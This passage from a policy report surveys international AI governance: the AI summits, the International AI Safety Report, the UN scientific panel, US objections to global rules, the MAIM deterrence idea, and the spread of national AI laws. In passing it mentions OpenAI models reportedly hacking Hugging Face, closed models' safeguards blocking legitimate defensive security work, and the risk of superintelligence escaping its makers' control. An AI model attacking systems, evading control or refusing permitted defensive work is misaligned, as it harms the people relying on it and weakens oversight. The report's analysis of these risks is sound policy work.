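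The United States and Britain both refused to sign the statement, for very different reasons, according to CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit*. A British spokesperson told the *Financial Times* that it lacked "practical clarity on global governance". The United States, where Donald Trump had returned to office three weeks earlier, had the opposite concern, and Vice President J.D. Vance used his speech to argue against heavy regulation. A firmer text might have won over Britain but would probably have been even less acceptable to Washington.

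By then, the chance to attract investment gave hosts another reason to want a large, friendly event. CSIS reports that France announced more than €109 billion in investment commitments. A government trying to attract AI companies and investors may not want to spend the week discussing when those companies should stop.

### New Delhi, February 2026

India's AI Impact Summit was the first in the series held in the Global South (Nolan 2026, *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*). *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit*, by the AI policy think tank IAPS, describes an event about using AI in areas such as finance, health care and farming. More than 20 heads of state attended, and the Indian government announced infrastructure investment pledges of over $250 billion.

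India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) published the official declaration, which covers seven subjects, including skills, science, energy efficiency and wider access to computing. It uses the word "voluntary" ten times and never uses the word "risk". In the security section, the endorsers recognised the importance of secure AI, voluntary industry-led measures, and policies that allow innovation while promoting the public interest. They also recognised a Trusted AI Commons, a shared collection of tools, benchmarks and good practice that any country can adapt.

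Much of the rest of the text "takes note" of new initiatives, such as a charter on access to AI resources and a network of scientific institutions. In diplomatic language, a government that takes note of something acknowledges it without necessarily supporting it. The United States and Britain, which had rejected the Paris text, endorsed this one, as did Russia and Iran.

IAPS found that the declaration did not mention frontier AI, in contrast to the speeches. Sam Altman of OpenAI told the summit that early forms of superintelligence might be a couple of years away, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind thought that artificial general intelligence could arrive within five years. Altman also suggested an international body for AI like the International Atomic Energy Agency. The American delegation explicitly rejected global governance of AI, which helps to explain why countries agreed to so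 little.

In the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments, the companies promised to share anonymised information about how people use AI and to improve their tests of how models perform in different languages and local settings. Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit* reports that the shared information should help governments understand AI's effects on jobs, skills and productivity. The Asia Group's *The Big Picture* lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Cohere among the participants, along with Indian developers such as Sarvam AI and BharatGen.

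Testing in more languages has some safety value, because a safeguard that works in English can fail in Hindi. But a company can keep both New Delhi promises while releasing a model it considers intolerably dangerous under its own Seoul framework. The Seoul commitments have no expiry date, so the New Delhi ones did not replace them. The New Delhi summit showed that a host could bring at least seven of the same developers together without asking them to go further on severe risks.

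### Geneva in 2027, then the United Arab Emirates

The fifth summit will take place at the Palexpo centre in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027, according to *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026), an announcement from BAKOM, the Swiss communications office. The Swiss president, Guy Parmelin, said in New Delhi that it would focus on international law and on building commonly accepted rules. BOOM's *Swiss President Announces Geneva As 2027 AI Impact Summit Host* also quotes him urging smaller nations to "organise" so that a few major powers do not control AI governance.

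The plan the Swiss government announced in August is more general. Its two priorities are to use AI for prosperity and progress and to make its use trustworthy, responsible and safe. These priorities allow severe risks to be on the agenda but do not guarantee that they will be. La Télé's *Sommet sur l’IA 2027 à Genève* (2026) gives the motto as "Bridging Innovation and Trust" and the expected cost as about six million francs. Sponsors are to have no influence. Fabiola Gianotti, who ran the physics laboratory CERN from 2016 to 2025, will be responsible for carrying out the plan.

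SceneNow's *UAE to Co-Chair 2027 AI Summit With Switzerland & Host 2028 Edition* reports that the United Arab Emirates will co-chair the Geneva summit and host the next one in 2028. Swissinfo reports that Switzerland had arranged its funding before the New Delhi summit. Having hosts for the next two summits is a good sign for anyone who values regular meetings, especially since the series has already continued through changes of government in Britain and the United States.

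However, the meetings are getting further apart. The gaps between the first four were about six, nine and twelve months, and the gap before Geneva will be sixteen. A frontier model can be released, spread around the world and become outdated in that time.

### How experts write the International AI Safety Report

The "State of the Science" report agreed at Bletchley became the International AI Safety Report. An interim edition appeared in May 2024, shortly before the Seoul summit. Full editions followed in January 2025 and February 2026, also timed to give officials a recent account of the evidence before a summit. In Seoul, the leaders said they intended to use such assessments to "guide and align" their policies where appropriate.

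Bengio leads a group of independent specialists, more than 100 of whom contributed to the 2026 edition. They review existing research on what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it creates and how well safeguards work. An advisory panel, with members nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations, comments on the drafts, and other experts also review them. Britain's AI Security Institute provides the staff who organise the work.

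Governments can criticise the AI report's text, but the chair and writers decide what goes into it. The IPCC gives governments much more control, since their delegates approve its summary for policymakers line by line. This makes it hard for a government to disown the summary, but the process is slow and lets every delegation try to soften the wording. The AI report can be quicker and blunter, but governments can more easily ignore findings they dislike because they never approved the text.

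The report still lags behind events. The evidence in the 2026 edition ends in December 2025, so it doesn't cover the software flaws that Mythos and other models found in April or the Medicare breach in June. The writers had published two short updates in late 2025 to narrow the gap between editions. Updates help only if officials read them, and the report's close link to the summits is less useful when the next summit is sixteen months away.

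It also relies heavily on Britain, which hosts the secretariat. No treaty obliges other countries to take over if a British government loses interest.

### The UN's scientific panel

The UN General Assembly has created a second scientific body, a panel with a stronger legal basis. The United Nations describes the panel's 40 members as leading scientists and experts from every region who serve in a personal capacity, independently of governments and companies. Bengio co-chairs it with Maria Ressa, a journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate.

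| | International AI Safety Report | UN scientific panel |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | Bletchley Park summit, 2023 | General Assembly resolution 79/325, 2025 |
| Who chooses the people | Governments nominate the advisers; the chair leads the independent writers | The General Assembly appoints the members |
| Subject | Abilities, risks and safeguards of general-purpose AI | Seven areas, including security, the economy, human rights, culture and governance |
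| Latest report | Second full edition, February 2026 | Preliminary report, 1 July 2026 |
| Meeting it informs | The AI summits | The UN Global Dialogue |

The panel will publish its first comprehensive report in 2027 and plans shorter briefs on particular topics. Its seven areas go far beyond catastrophic risk and include agriculture, child safety and the environment, so an official who wants a detailed account of biological or cyber risk will probably get more from the safety report.

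The UN panel's main advantage is that it belongs to all countries. A country that had no part in the Bletchley or Seoul summits can still treat the panel's work as its own, and a government that distrusts Britain or the United States has less reason to dismiss it. If shared science must come before binding rules, agreement among the 28 countries at Bletchley would not be enough for a treaty that nearly every country has to join.

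The panel's leaders remain worried about catastrophic risk despite its wider mandate. When the preliminary report came out, Bengio said that science "currently cannot guarantee" that increasingly capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm, either by itself or through malicious users. Ressa warned of risks "to our species". The panel also warned that conclusive evidence may come too late to act on, yet a government could use the need for shared evidence as an excuse to wait for one more report. Supporters of summits therefore need to specify how much agreement is enough to justify action, which the summit texts don't do.

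In Paris, the signatories asked for governance efforts to complement each other and avoid duplication. The two reports overlap a good deal. A sensible division would keep the safety report fast and technical and have the UN panel take the main findings to governments that have no testing institute. Bengio's role in both makes this easier to arrange, but it also means that critics of his views on AI risk may distrust both.

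### The UN Global Dialogue, 6–7 July 2026

The panel presented its preliminary findings at the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva. The resolution that created the panel also set up the Dialogue, which governments had promised in the Global Digital Compact, a 2024 UN agreement. The United Nations (2026) had named Egriselda López of El Salvador and Rein Tammsaar of Estonia as the Dialogue's co-chairs before it began.

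The Global Dialogue on AI Governance has a mandate to discuss international cooperation, share lessons and hold open discussions on governance, as quoted in Digital Watch's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance inaugural meeting*. Its stated purpose is to help AI contribute to the UN's development goals and to close digital divides. This wording allows discussion of catastrophic risk but doesn't require it. Safe AI was one of four themes in the planned programme, according to Digital Watch's *UN invites leaders for AI governance dialogue*.

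More than 3,000 people took part in the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, including delegations from 163 countries and over 60 ministers, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. More than 1,000 organisations from outside government were also represented. The 163 countries far outnumber the 90 that endorsed the New Delhi Declaration, so attendance alone was a gain. Aneja and Gupta (2026), in *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, call the Dialogue a rare opportunity at a time when other routes to international cooperation are shrinking. The Global Network Initiative's *Reflections on the Inaugural UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) reports that campaigners, academics and companies met in Geneva straight after the Dialogue to discuss how they could take part in AI governance.

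The co-chairs identified four areas of "emerging convergence", which appear in UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*:

- AI offers large benefits, but governments must weigh them against its risks and build countries' capacity to use it.
- Unequal access to computing power, data and skills affects which countries can develop, govern and benefit from AI, so they need investment and cooperation.
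- Governments and others must protect human rights throughout AI's development and use, and especially protect children.
- No single government, company or institution can govern AI alone, and the UN is a distinctive place to work on shared approaches.

These four points don't mention catastrophic risk, loss of control, or AI-assisted biological or cyber weapons. The only specific danger in them is harm to children. The co-chairs had heard stronger warnings. Bengio had made his statement about catastrophic harm five days earlier, and UN Ukraine's *New Global Dialogue Urges to Shape AI Around People, Rights, and Trust* reports that the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, opened the meeting by describing AI as an experiment on society "without a plan, and without consent".

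The supporters' argument depends on governments reaching a shared view of catastrophic risk, but the co-chairs of the widest meeting yet held on AI governance did not list one. This omission doesn't show that delegates thought the risk unimportant, because a list of shared views among 163 delegations was always likely to favour subjects on which few governments disagree.

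## The case against global rules

The United States, the government with the most power over frontier AI, opposes global rules outright. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected "centralized control and global governance of AI", according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*. That year the U.S. government also told the UN's disarmament committee that efforts to control AI through global bodies were "counterproductive" and that AI governance must respect national sovereignty. Other opponents have different reasons, and some would accept a limited agreement.

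### The national lead

The US administration believes that AI will bring enormous wealth and power to whichever country leads in it, and that international rules would slow the leader down. President Trump told the UN General Assembly in September 2026 that whoever masters the technology first wins (Kovac, 2026, *Trump rejects AI regulation, citing parallels with climate change in UN address*). He refused to "stifle growth of something that will be bigger than the industrial revolution".

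Trump repeated the message on 19 November in Shenzhen, at the summit of APEC, a group of 21 Pacific Rim economies. He called AI "almost completely good" but said it had "some bad elements" that needed careful management. Reports differ on what he said next. According to *APEC serves as a backdrop for big power politics* (Castillo and Kurtenbach, 2026), he vowed to oppose "globalist" efforts to regulate or stifle AI. *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (IANS, 2026), which relies on White House press pool reports, reports that he opposed "any form of robust regulation", which would rule out strict American laws as well as a treaty. He more likely said "globalist", since he had rejected a "globalist scheme" for AI at the UN two months earlier.

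Kratsios (2026) gave the fullest version of the argument in New Delhi, in *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*. He said that the four largest American AI companies planned to spend nearly $700 billion on infrastructure that year, and that more than three quarters of the billion people using leading American AI platforms were outside the United States. On this view, other countries benefit from the American lead and would lose those benefits if regulation scared off the investment. The R Street Institute's *America Can Still Lose the AI Race* adds that many countries find Chinese open models appealing because they are cheap and easy to get. The paper predicts that China will build the foundations of an AI-infused world if the United States fails to spread its own technology.

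The lead is also short. Scher and colleagues put it at roughly six months.

That is a good reason not to stop alone, but a much weaker reason to refuse a limit that binds both countries, because freezing both where they stand would leave the United States ahead. In *MAD problem*, Tong Zhao, an arms-control expert at the Carnegie Endowment, describes Chinese strategists as generally sceptical of agreements with a technologically superior partner. China's "unequal treaties" of the 19th century have made its officials wary of deals that might lock the country into second place.

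Supporters of cooperation also think that racing endangers the winner. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, respondents rated competitive pressure and governance failure as severe risks, with a 14–17% chance of catastrophic outcomes under business as usual. Some of the racing companies agree that they need outside help to slow down. The Center for American Progress quotes Anthropic as wanting a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism for coordinated pacing" as soon as possible. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI, Dario Amodei and Sam Altman, asked the Security Council for shared rules the day after Trump's UN speech.

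Another reply is that the US and China are racing less than Washington believes. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* argues that the idea of a race may rest on basic misconceptions about China's priorities. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *China and the United States Are Racing Towards Different Ends in AI* describes Chinese leaders as more open to sharing what they learn. This may be right, but a rival with different aims can still build a dangerous model.

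Better evidence about China's plans could settle some of this dispute, but not the question of who ought to decide. Kratsios says that AI governance "must be local" because it should serve the needs of particular people. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* argues that a regulatory gap in any one country could grow into a risk for all of them, and the FortiGate attacks support this point. Despite Kratsios's position, the administration is willing to restrict AI abroad when it writes the restrictions. Days before the Shenzhen speech, the United States moved to stop several countries from giving Chinese companies remote access to advanced AI chips, according to Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* (2026).

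### Would only open societies comply?

In a *New York Times* interview in May 2025, Vice President J.D. Vance worried that if the United States paused, China might not. Many opponents of a treaty share this fear, and they make a serious argument that a one-party state could cheat more easily. It can order a laboratory to keep quiet and imprison anyone who talks, while an American laboratory would have to hide a violation from its own staff, journalists, courts and shareholders. The Soviet Union, for example, joined the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons and then secretly ran a huge programme to make them.

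In the earlier example, where one defector is enough to cause a catastrophe, a state did better by holding back if it saw more than a 25% chance that all the others would too. But that calculation left out the harm of falling behind a rival. Suppose there are only two states, and a state that holds back while the other races loses a further 20. Holding back now gives it 7.5 if its rival complies and −22.5 if its rival cheats, while racing gives it 0 either way. It therefore does better by holding back only if it is more than 75% sure that its rival will comply.

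Suppose also that a state racing alone wins a prize worth 20. Racing then beats holding back even when the rival is certain to comply, because 20 is more than 7.5, so inspections could not solve the problem. The administration talks as if such a prize exists, whereas people who fear superintelligence think the "winner" would lose control of it along with everyone else. What a government believes about the prize may therefore matter more than whether it trusts its rival.

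Supporters of a treaty say that distrust between countries is a reason for inspections. Amodei suggested to the Security Council that countries start with small agreements they could all accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, and then build ways to check that each country keeps its commitments. A government that starts small loses little if its rival cheats. The distrust is mutual, since some people in China suspect that requests to share safety data are a ruse to steal Chinese technology.

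Apart from the prize, this is almost entirely a factual dispute about whether inspectors would detect cheating and how much a cheater could gain before they did.

### A power to stop AI anywhere

To stop a dangerous training run wherever it happens, an international body would have to know where the world's large chip clusters are and roughly what they are doing, and be able to shut them down. Whoever controlled that body could use it to hold back a competitor or decide which countries get advanced AI. Kratsios warned in New Delhi that bureaucratic management in the name of safety makes it more likely that someone will use AI for "tyrannical control". He also said that a focus on speculative risks "entrenches incumbents".

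Some critics of American power have a similar fear. According to Roytburg, Pakistan told the Security Council that safety measures "must not become instruments of denial of technology". In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face, a company that distributes open models. Clément Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, told the council that when his team tried to defend itself with closed American models, their safeguards blocked the work, so the team used an open Chinese model instead. Delangue thinks control by a few companies and countries is a bigger risk than powerful AI. Under a global licensing system, the model his team needed might not have been available.

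Roytburg also observes that a few well-funded companies could most easily meet the safety rules that Amodei and Altman want. This gives other governments a reason to check who would benefit from the details of those rules, though it doesn't make the two men insincere.

Scher and colleagues reply that a race could concentrate power far more. If a developer built superintelligence and kept control of it, perhaps one to ten people would hold the most powerful technology in the world, and there would be few means of preventing permanent authoritarian rule. An agency that can only forbid training would never have such a system. Trager and colleagues' certification scheme would spread power further by leaving most enforcement to national regulators.

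This comparison persuades only people who think superintelligence will probably arrive and stay under its makers' control. The draft treaty is also vague about its dangers. Scher and colleagues say only that safeguards probably exist against governments misusing the powers it would give them at home. The treaty should spell out those safeguards, because it would put nearly all large chip clusters under supervision and allow military strikes.

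People could agree on every probability and still disagree about global rules. Someone who cares most about political freedom may prefer a small risk of catastrophe to a powerful, unelected agency, and no experiment will show that this preference is mistaken.

### Rules written too early

Kratsios compared AI to nuclear power, which he thinks governments held back for decades out of fear. He still supports a national framework that protects children, workers and intellectual property, and would mostly update existing rules for particular uses and industries. A hospital regulator, for example, can already recognise a dangerous medical device, but nobody can yet say exactly which general-purpose models are too dangerous to train.

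Trump made a cruder version of the argument at the UN, saying that AI's critics are the same people who gave false warnings about global warming. Kovac points out that Trump's claims about the climate are false. Even if they were true, they would have no bearing on whether a model can help someone make a pathogen.

The record on AI rules supports the opponents better than Trump's analogy does. The EU's compute threshold was in dispute within about a year of the AI Act's entry into force, and Scher and colleagues' draft treaty also began to look outdated within a year. A parliament can amend a bad statute by a simple vote, but amending a treaty requires other governments to agree, and any government that benefits from the old rule can refuse.

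The best reply is that waiting can also be irreversible, as Barnett (2026) argues in *The Closing Window*. Governments could lose the ability to restrain AI as powerful chips spread, as better algorithms reduce the computing power AI needs, or once someone releases a catastrophically dangerous model. Because researchers understand AI development poorly, governments may not know when they have passed the point of no return. Barnett therefore recommends measures that keep restraint possible later and, in his judgement, impose relatively little burden now.

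This is a good argument for tracking chips and building inspection agencies, but a much weaker one for fixing detailed limits today. A treaty can also reduce the risk of lasting mistakes by leaving the details to protocols or by expiring unless its members renew it. Nuclear power is not a clear warning against treaties, because national regulation, construction costs and accidents did much more to hold it back. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty explicitly recognises its members' right to peaceful nuclear energy.

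Governments may not be able to find out in time how fast they are losing options. Until they know, they have to choose whether they would rather risk losing some of AI's benefits through a bad rule or being unable to stop a disaster.

### Deterrence instead of agreement

In March 2025 Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the AI entrepreneur Alexandr Wang described a form of restraint that needs no treaty. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) calls it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Under MAIM, states would deter one another from seeking AI dominance by threatening to sabotage any project that came too close to achieving it.

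The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #49* argues that a state that builds superintelligence could undermine its rivals' security if it keeps control of it, and everyone's if it loses control. Rivals therefore have reason to wreck the project before it succeeds. They could begin with covert sabotage, move on to open cyberattacks and, as a last resort, strike the data centres. A government that expects such attacks has much less reason to start the project.

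Unlike a treaty, MAIM doesn't require governments to trust each other or win a legislature's approval. It could also slow the race. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) explains that a state in a race tries to slow its rival while speeding itself up, whereas mutual deterrence slows both. *Superintelligence Strategy* says it is not calling for attacks but describing a standoff that may soon exist anyway.

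Nuclear deterrence had a great advantage over AI deterrence because a missile launch is hard to miss. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* argues that the United States and China cannot watch each other's AI projects well enough. One of them might miss a real breakthrough, or mistake normal work for a threat and attack. The problem gets worse if a few researchers with a handful of chips can make important advances, because a saboteur would have almost nothing to target.

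Deterrence also requires computer security strong enough to keep AI projects' models from criminals and terrorists, but weak enough for rival states to observe and sabotage the projects, as *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) explains. Developers have strong reasons to improve their security, and AI may help them do it. If cyberattacks and covert sabotage stopped working, rival states would be left with only missiles, a situation *Against racing to AGI* calls "dangerously unstable".

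*The jackpot jinx or why superintelligence strategy is wrong* argues that MAIM never settles into a Nash equilibrium, where no side can do better by changing only its own behaviour. That goes too far, because if every project were sure to fail, not starting one would be a stable choice. Deterrence can fail when sabotage is unreliable. If an attempt costs a state 2 and success is worth 20, it is worth trying whenever the chance of escaping sabotage is above 10%. Retaliation and fear of losing control of the system would both raise that threshold.

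In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply to critics that no superpower would stay passive while a rival turned a lead in AI into an insurmountable advantage. If they are right, governments will threaten sabotage with or without a treaty, and can only make those threats more or less stable. To make them more stable, *Superintelligence Strategy* suggests building data centres far from cities, distinguishing acceptable AI projects from threatening ones, and allowing inspections.

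With those additions, deterrence begins to resemble a treaty, and Scher and colleagues' draft treaty also relies on the threat of sabotage against anyone who breaks it. Under their draft, a government would at least know in advance what it must not do, and MAIM needs an equally clear line to work. Most of this disagreement is about what spies can see and saboteurs can reach, which are questions of fact. The rest is about how much risk of war a government should accept to prevent a catastrophe that may never come.

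### Opponents who would accept a narrow deal

Trump sometimes rejects even modest international arrangements. In September 2026, before meeting President Xi Jinping in Washington, he wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that the US Department of Justice was a sufficient guardrail. On this view, prosecutors and courts can deal with AI's harms after they happen, and governments don't need to make commitments to each other.

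His administration has been more flexible. It endorsed the nonbinding New Delhi Declaration, and Digital Watch's *UNGA 80, US rejects a centralised AI rulebook* reports that the United States prefers to work with like-minded nations. Perry World House's *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0* finds that the administration has narrowed the work of the AI safety institutes to cybersecurity and alignment (making AI do what people intend), where failures could threaten national security. In the same week as Trump's post, his treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the United States had proposed that it and China notify each other of AI incidents affecting national security.

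Brundage and Werner (2025), in *America First Meets Safety First*, had urged Trump to go further and strike an "AI deal" with China. They accept that the two countries are fierce competitors, and present the deal as a way for Trump to be remembered as a peacemaker. Such a deal would require neither a UN agency nor a commitment to global governance.

An agreement to report incidents avoids most of the objections to global rules. It lets the leader keep almost all of its lead, gives no agency the power to stop a project, and can still work when the technology changes. A country that cheats gains little. But the agreement would not stop any developer from training a model that its own government considers too dangerous.

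## Have national AI laws been copied?

Governments can copy each other's laws without an international agreement, and a great many have done so in data protection. The EU adopted its General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) in 2016 and applied it from May 2018. Supporters of the Brussels Effect usually cite the GDPR first, so it is a fair benchmark for how widely the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 have been copied.

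### The data protection benchmark

By March 2025, 172 countries had a data privacy law, according to Greenleaf's *172 Countries with Data Privacy Laws* (2025). An average of 3.3 countries a year have passed their first since Sweden did in 1973, rising to 5.4 a year since 2020. The total overstates the GDPR's influence, because it includes EU members and many laws older than the GDPR. It also depends on what counts as a privacy law, since Apacible-Bernardo and Bushey counted only 144 countries in *Data protection and privacy laws now in effect in 144 countries*.

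The laws that came after the GDPR are better evidence. MLex's *The GDPR resonates globally, perhaps even more outside Europe than in it* reports that more than 40 countries in Asia, Africa and Latin America enacted data protection laws in the five years after the GDPR took effect. Twelve countries enacted such laws in the year to March 2022, and *Now 157 Countries* (Greenleaf, 2022) found substantial GDPR influence in most of their laws.

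Few data protection laws are close copies of one another. *The Political Economy of Data Protection Laws* (McNicholas and Crum, 2024) compared their wording statistically. One of its scales runs from 0, for texts that match, to 1, for texts with nothing in common. India's Companies Act of 1956, a known copy of a British act, scores 0.147 against the original. Two unrelated tax provisions from the United States and Germany score 0.795. The average pair of data protection laws scores 0.386, slightly closer than the first US copyright act is to the British statute that influenced it. Only 1.4% of pairs score below 0.2, although 14% count as similar on a second measure.

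McNicholas and Crum found more copying within regions than directly from the GDPR. Barbados and Antigua and Barbuda, for example, both allow organisations to process personal data in order to administer justice. The GDPR's list of lawful grounds doesn't include this, but Britain's 1998 data protection act did, so both countries may have drawn on British law. The most similar pairs of data protection laws came 3.5 years apart on average, compared with 28 years for a set of bills of rights. McNicholas and Crum conclude that many legislatures imitated a law before anyone could see how well it worked.

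A law that closely copies another can still be weak. Sonnenberg, in *A Regulatory Clustering of Privacy Laws*, scored the written privacy laws of several countries and found Ghana's and Brazil's closest to the GDPR. Both ranked lowest for enforcement intensity. Ghana passed its law in 2012, before the GDPR existed, so its resemblance presumably comes from the EU's 1995 directive.

Countries had a practical reason to follow Europe on data protection. The EU allows personal data to flow freely to countries whose protection it judges adequate, and CEPA lists keeping data flowing with Europe among the motives for GDPR-style laws. The AI Act offers no comparable reward. Companies in a country that copies it still have to satisfy European regulators separately.

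The effects of copying the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, may also have discouraged some governments from copying its AI rules. *How the Brussels Effect Hinders Innovation in the Global South* (2026), from ITIF, a Washington think tank that generally opposes heavy technology regulation, argues that GDPR-style rules have held back innovation in poorer countries and that these countries need alternatives to EU-style rules for AI.

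### Which parts of the AI Act spread

The European Commission's draft AI Act of April 2021 dealt almost entirely with uses of AI, such as sorting job applicants. In their history of legal definitions of AI, Lenhart, Adams and colleagues describe how ChatGPT forced lawmakers to fit general-purpose models into this design, and how negotiators argued about these models until the last minute. Foreign drafters could therefore study the risk categories for nearly three years before negotiators settled the duties that matter far more for catastrophic risk, those on the most capable models.

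| Country | Status in late 2026 | Resemblance to the AI Act | Rules for the most capable models |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | In force since January 2026, with most fines deferred | Stricter duties for listed uses; labels for AI content | Yes, starting at 10^26 FLOP |
| Brazil | Senate passed a bill in December 2024; the lower house has yet to vote | Levels of risk | In the Senate's text, for general-purpose systems with systemic risk |
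| Vietnam | In force since March 2026 | Levels of risk | No compute threshold |
| Kazakhstan | In force since January 2026 | Levels of risk; some banned uses | No compute threshold |
| Canada | Bill died in January 2025 | Duties for "high-impact" systems | Proposed as a late amendment |
| Japan | In force since 2025 | Very little | None |

Vietnam and Kazakhstan both passed their AI laws in late 2025, more than a year after the EU's AI Act entered into force. Their drafters took the Act's general method of sorting AI systems by risk, and Kazakhstan's ban on social scoring closely resembles the EU's. In both countries, the main duties depend on what people use a system for, so a developer could train a dangerous model and face few of those duties until somebody put it to a use listed in the law.

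Canada's government introduced its AI bill in June 2022, five months before ChatGPT was released. In late 2023 it proposed extra duties for general-purpose systems, at about the time EU negotiators were agreeing on theirs. The bill lapsed when the prime minister ended the parliamentary session, so neither the original rules nor the extra duties became law, even though Canada has close ties to Europe and a strong AI industry.

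Brazil is the clearest case of a country that followed the EU on data protection but has hesitated over AI. Its Senate approved an AI bill after nearly 200 amendments, with rules that depend on a system's effect on human life and fundamental rights (Brasil de Fato, 2024). In June 2026 the president of the lower house, Hugo Motta, postponed the vote until the two houses could agree (Lins, *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado*, 2026). A month later, *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal* (Startupi, 2026) reported that the bill would have to wait until after the elections. On 1 October it was still in the lower house, with 37 other proposals attached (Senado Notícias, *Descartada em encontro de EUA e China, regulação da IA é analisada*, 2026).

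In May 2025, Japan's parliament passed a different kind of law, which promotes AI research and use, calls for companies to cooperate with government policy, and allows the government to investigate harmful cases and give guidance. It contains no fines and no list of high-risk uses. Japan had followed Europe closely enough on privacy to win one of the EU's adequacy decisions, so countries that followed Europe on privacy won't necessarily follow it on AI.

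### South Korea's mixture

South Korea is the only one of the six with binding duties in force for the most capable models. Its parliament passed the AI Basic Act in December 2024, four months after the EU's law entered into force.

Korea's rules on uses of AI resemble the EU's. Future of Privacy Forum's *SK AI Framework Act Comparison Table* (2025) shows that both laws put stricter duties on AI in areas such as hiring, education and essential services, and both require risk management, human oversight and documentation. But Korea left out all eight of the EU's bans. Its maximum fine is 30 million won, or about $20,000, while the EU's can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover.

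In *Korea's New AI Law*, Lee-Makiyama, Parc and Lozano call the similarities to the EU's AI Act superficial, because the Korean law merged 19 domestic proposals, combines regulation with support for industry, and relies mostly on oversight after a product reaches the market. They are right that the law is not a copy of the AI Act. But its list of sensitive uses is so similar to Europe's, which had been public since 2021, that Korean legislators probably looked at it.

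Korea followed the United States in setting a compute threshold for the most capable models, and the evidence of borrowing is unusually direct. The Act left the threshold to a decree, and the Ministry of Science and ICT's *Draft Enforcement Decree of the Basic Act on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) set it at 10^26 FLOP. The ministry cited "overseas regulatory trends", giving the American figure as its example, and noted both the EU's 10^25 and California's 10^26.

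South Korea's 10^26 figure more likely came from President Biden's 2023 executive order, or from the Californian bills that repeated it, than from California's finished law, SB 53. Lee (2026), in *South Korea's AI Basic Act*, describes the figure as part of the draft decree released on 8 September 2025, three weeks before California's governor signed SB 53. President Trump had revoked Biden's order by then, so Korea's ministry adopted a number that the US government no longer used.

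Korea also narrowed the rule. According to the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*, a system must pass the compute threshold, use state-of-the-art technology and have a potentially broad impact on fundamental rights. *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* (Jie, 2026) reports that when the law took effect, the government believed no existing model anywhere met these criteria. The government also said that no domestic service yet counted as high-impact, so the law's strictest duties applied to nobody on its first day.

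Lawyers still disagree about who Korea's AI Basic Act covers. In *어디까지 고영향 AI인가…AI기본법 적용 현장서 혼선*, 김 (2026) reports lawyer Kang Ji-won's warning that a bank that screens loan applicants with its own AI might escape the law by claiming that it provides loans, not AI. The EU avoids this problem by also putting duties on organisations that use AI systems in their work. Korea copied the EU's list of sensitive uses but not these duties, which are needed for the list to work.

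### Europe postpones its own rules

The EU has since delayed the part of the AI Act that other countries copied most, its duties for high-risk systems. An amendment known as the Digital Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the duties for listed uses such as hiring will now start on 2 December 2027 instead of August 2026. Those for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices will start on 2 August 2028 instead of August 2027.

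The amendment also tightened the AI Act in one way, by banning AI apps that create fake nude images of people. It left in place the duties on general-purpose models with systemic risk, which the EU has been able to enforce since August 2026, so the Act is about as strong as before on catastrophic risk. A government that copied only the Act's risk categories now has rules that mostly do not yet apply in the EU.

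The best evidence that delays to the EU's law affected its imitators comes from South Korea. Lee writes that the government introduced a grace period on fines partly because even the EU's law, with its longer timetable, had faced delays. Korean companies had also been pressing for more time. In a December 2025 survey of 101 Korean AI start-ups, 98% said they were not ready to comply, and BSA, a software industry group, asked the government to suspend the Korean Act's main duties on businesses.

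The timing limits how much of this the amendment can explain. Korea's ministry raised the idea of a grace period in September 2025 and promised one of at least a year on 12 November, a week before the Commission formally proposed the Digital Omnibus. Korean officials could see that Europe was struggling with its timetable, but they could not have been reacting to the formal proposal. A better test of the amendment's influence will come in early 2027, when they can first end the grace period. Jie reports that they may extend it depending on international standards and market conditions, so the EU's new dates would give them a convenient reason to do so.

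Korea does not seem to be heading for stricter rules. On 6 November 2026, its national AI strategy committee decided to amend existing laws before writing new ones, except on defence and security (김, 2026, *AI 입법, 기존 법률 개정 우선…국가AI전략위 3차 전체회의서 확정*). The amendment that took effect in July mostly promotes AI, for example by having public bodies consider AI products first (Edaily, 2026, *AI기본법 시행 반년…‘세계 두 번째’ 타이틀 뒤 남은 과제는*).

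The delay in Brazil is reportedly due to the election and disagreement between the two houses, which are enough to explain it without reference to Europe.

### From California to New York

The clearest copying of a frontier AI law has happened inside the United States, where the final version of New York's RAISE Act drew on California's SB 53. The first version could not have copied the finished Californian law, because New York's legislature passed it in June 2025, three months before California's governor signed SB 53.

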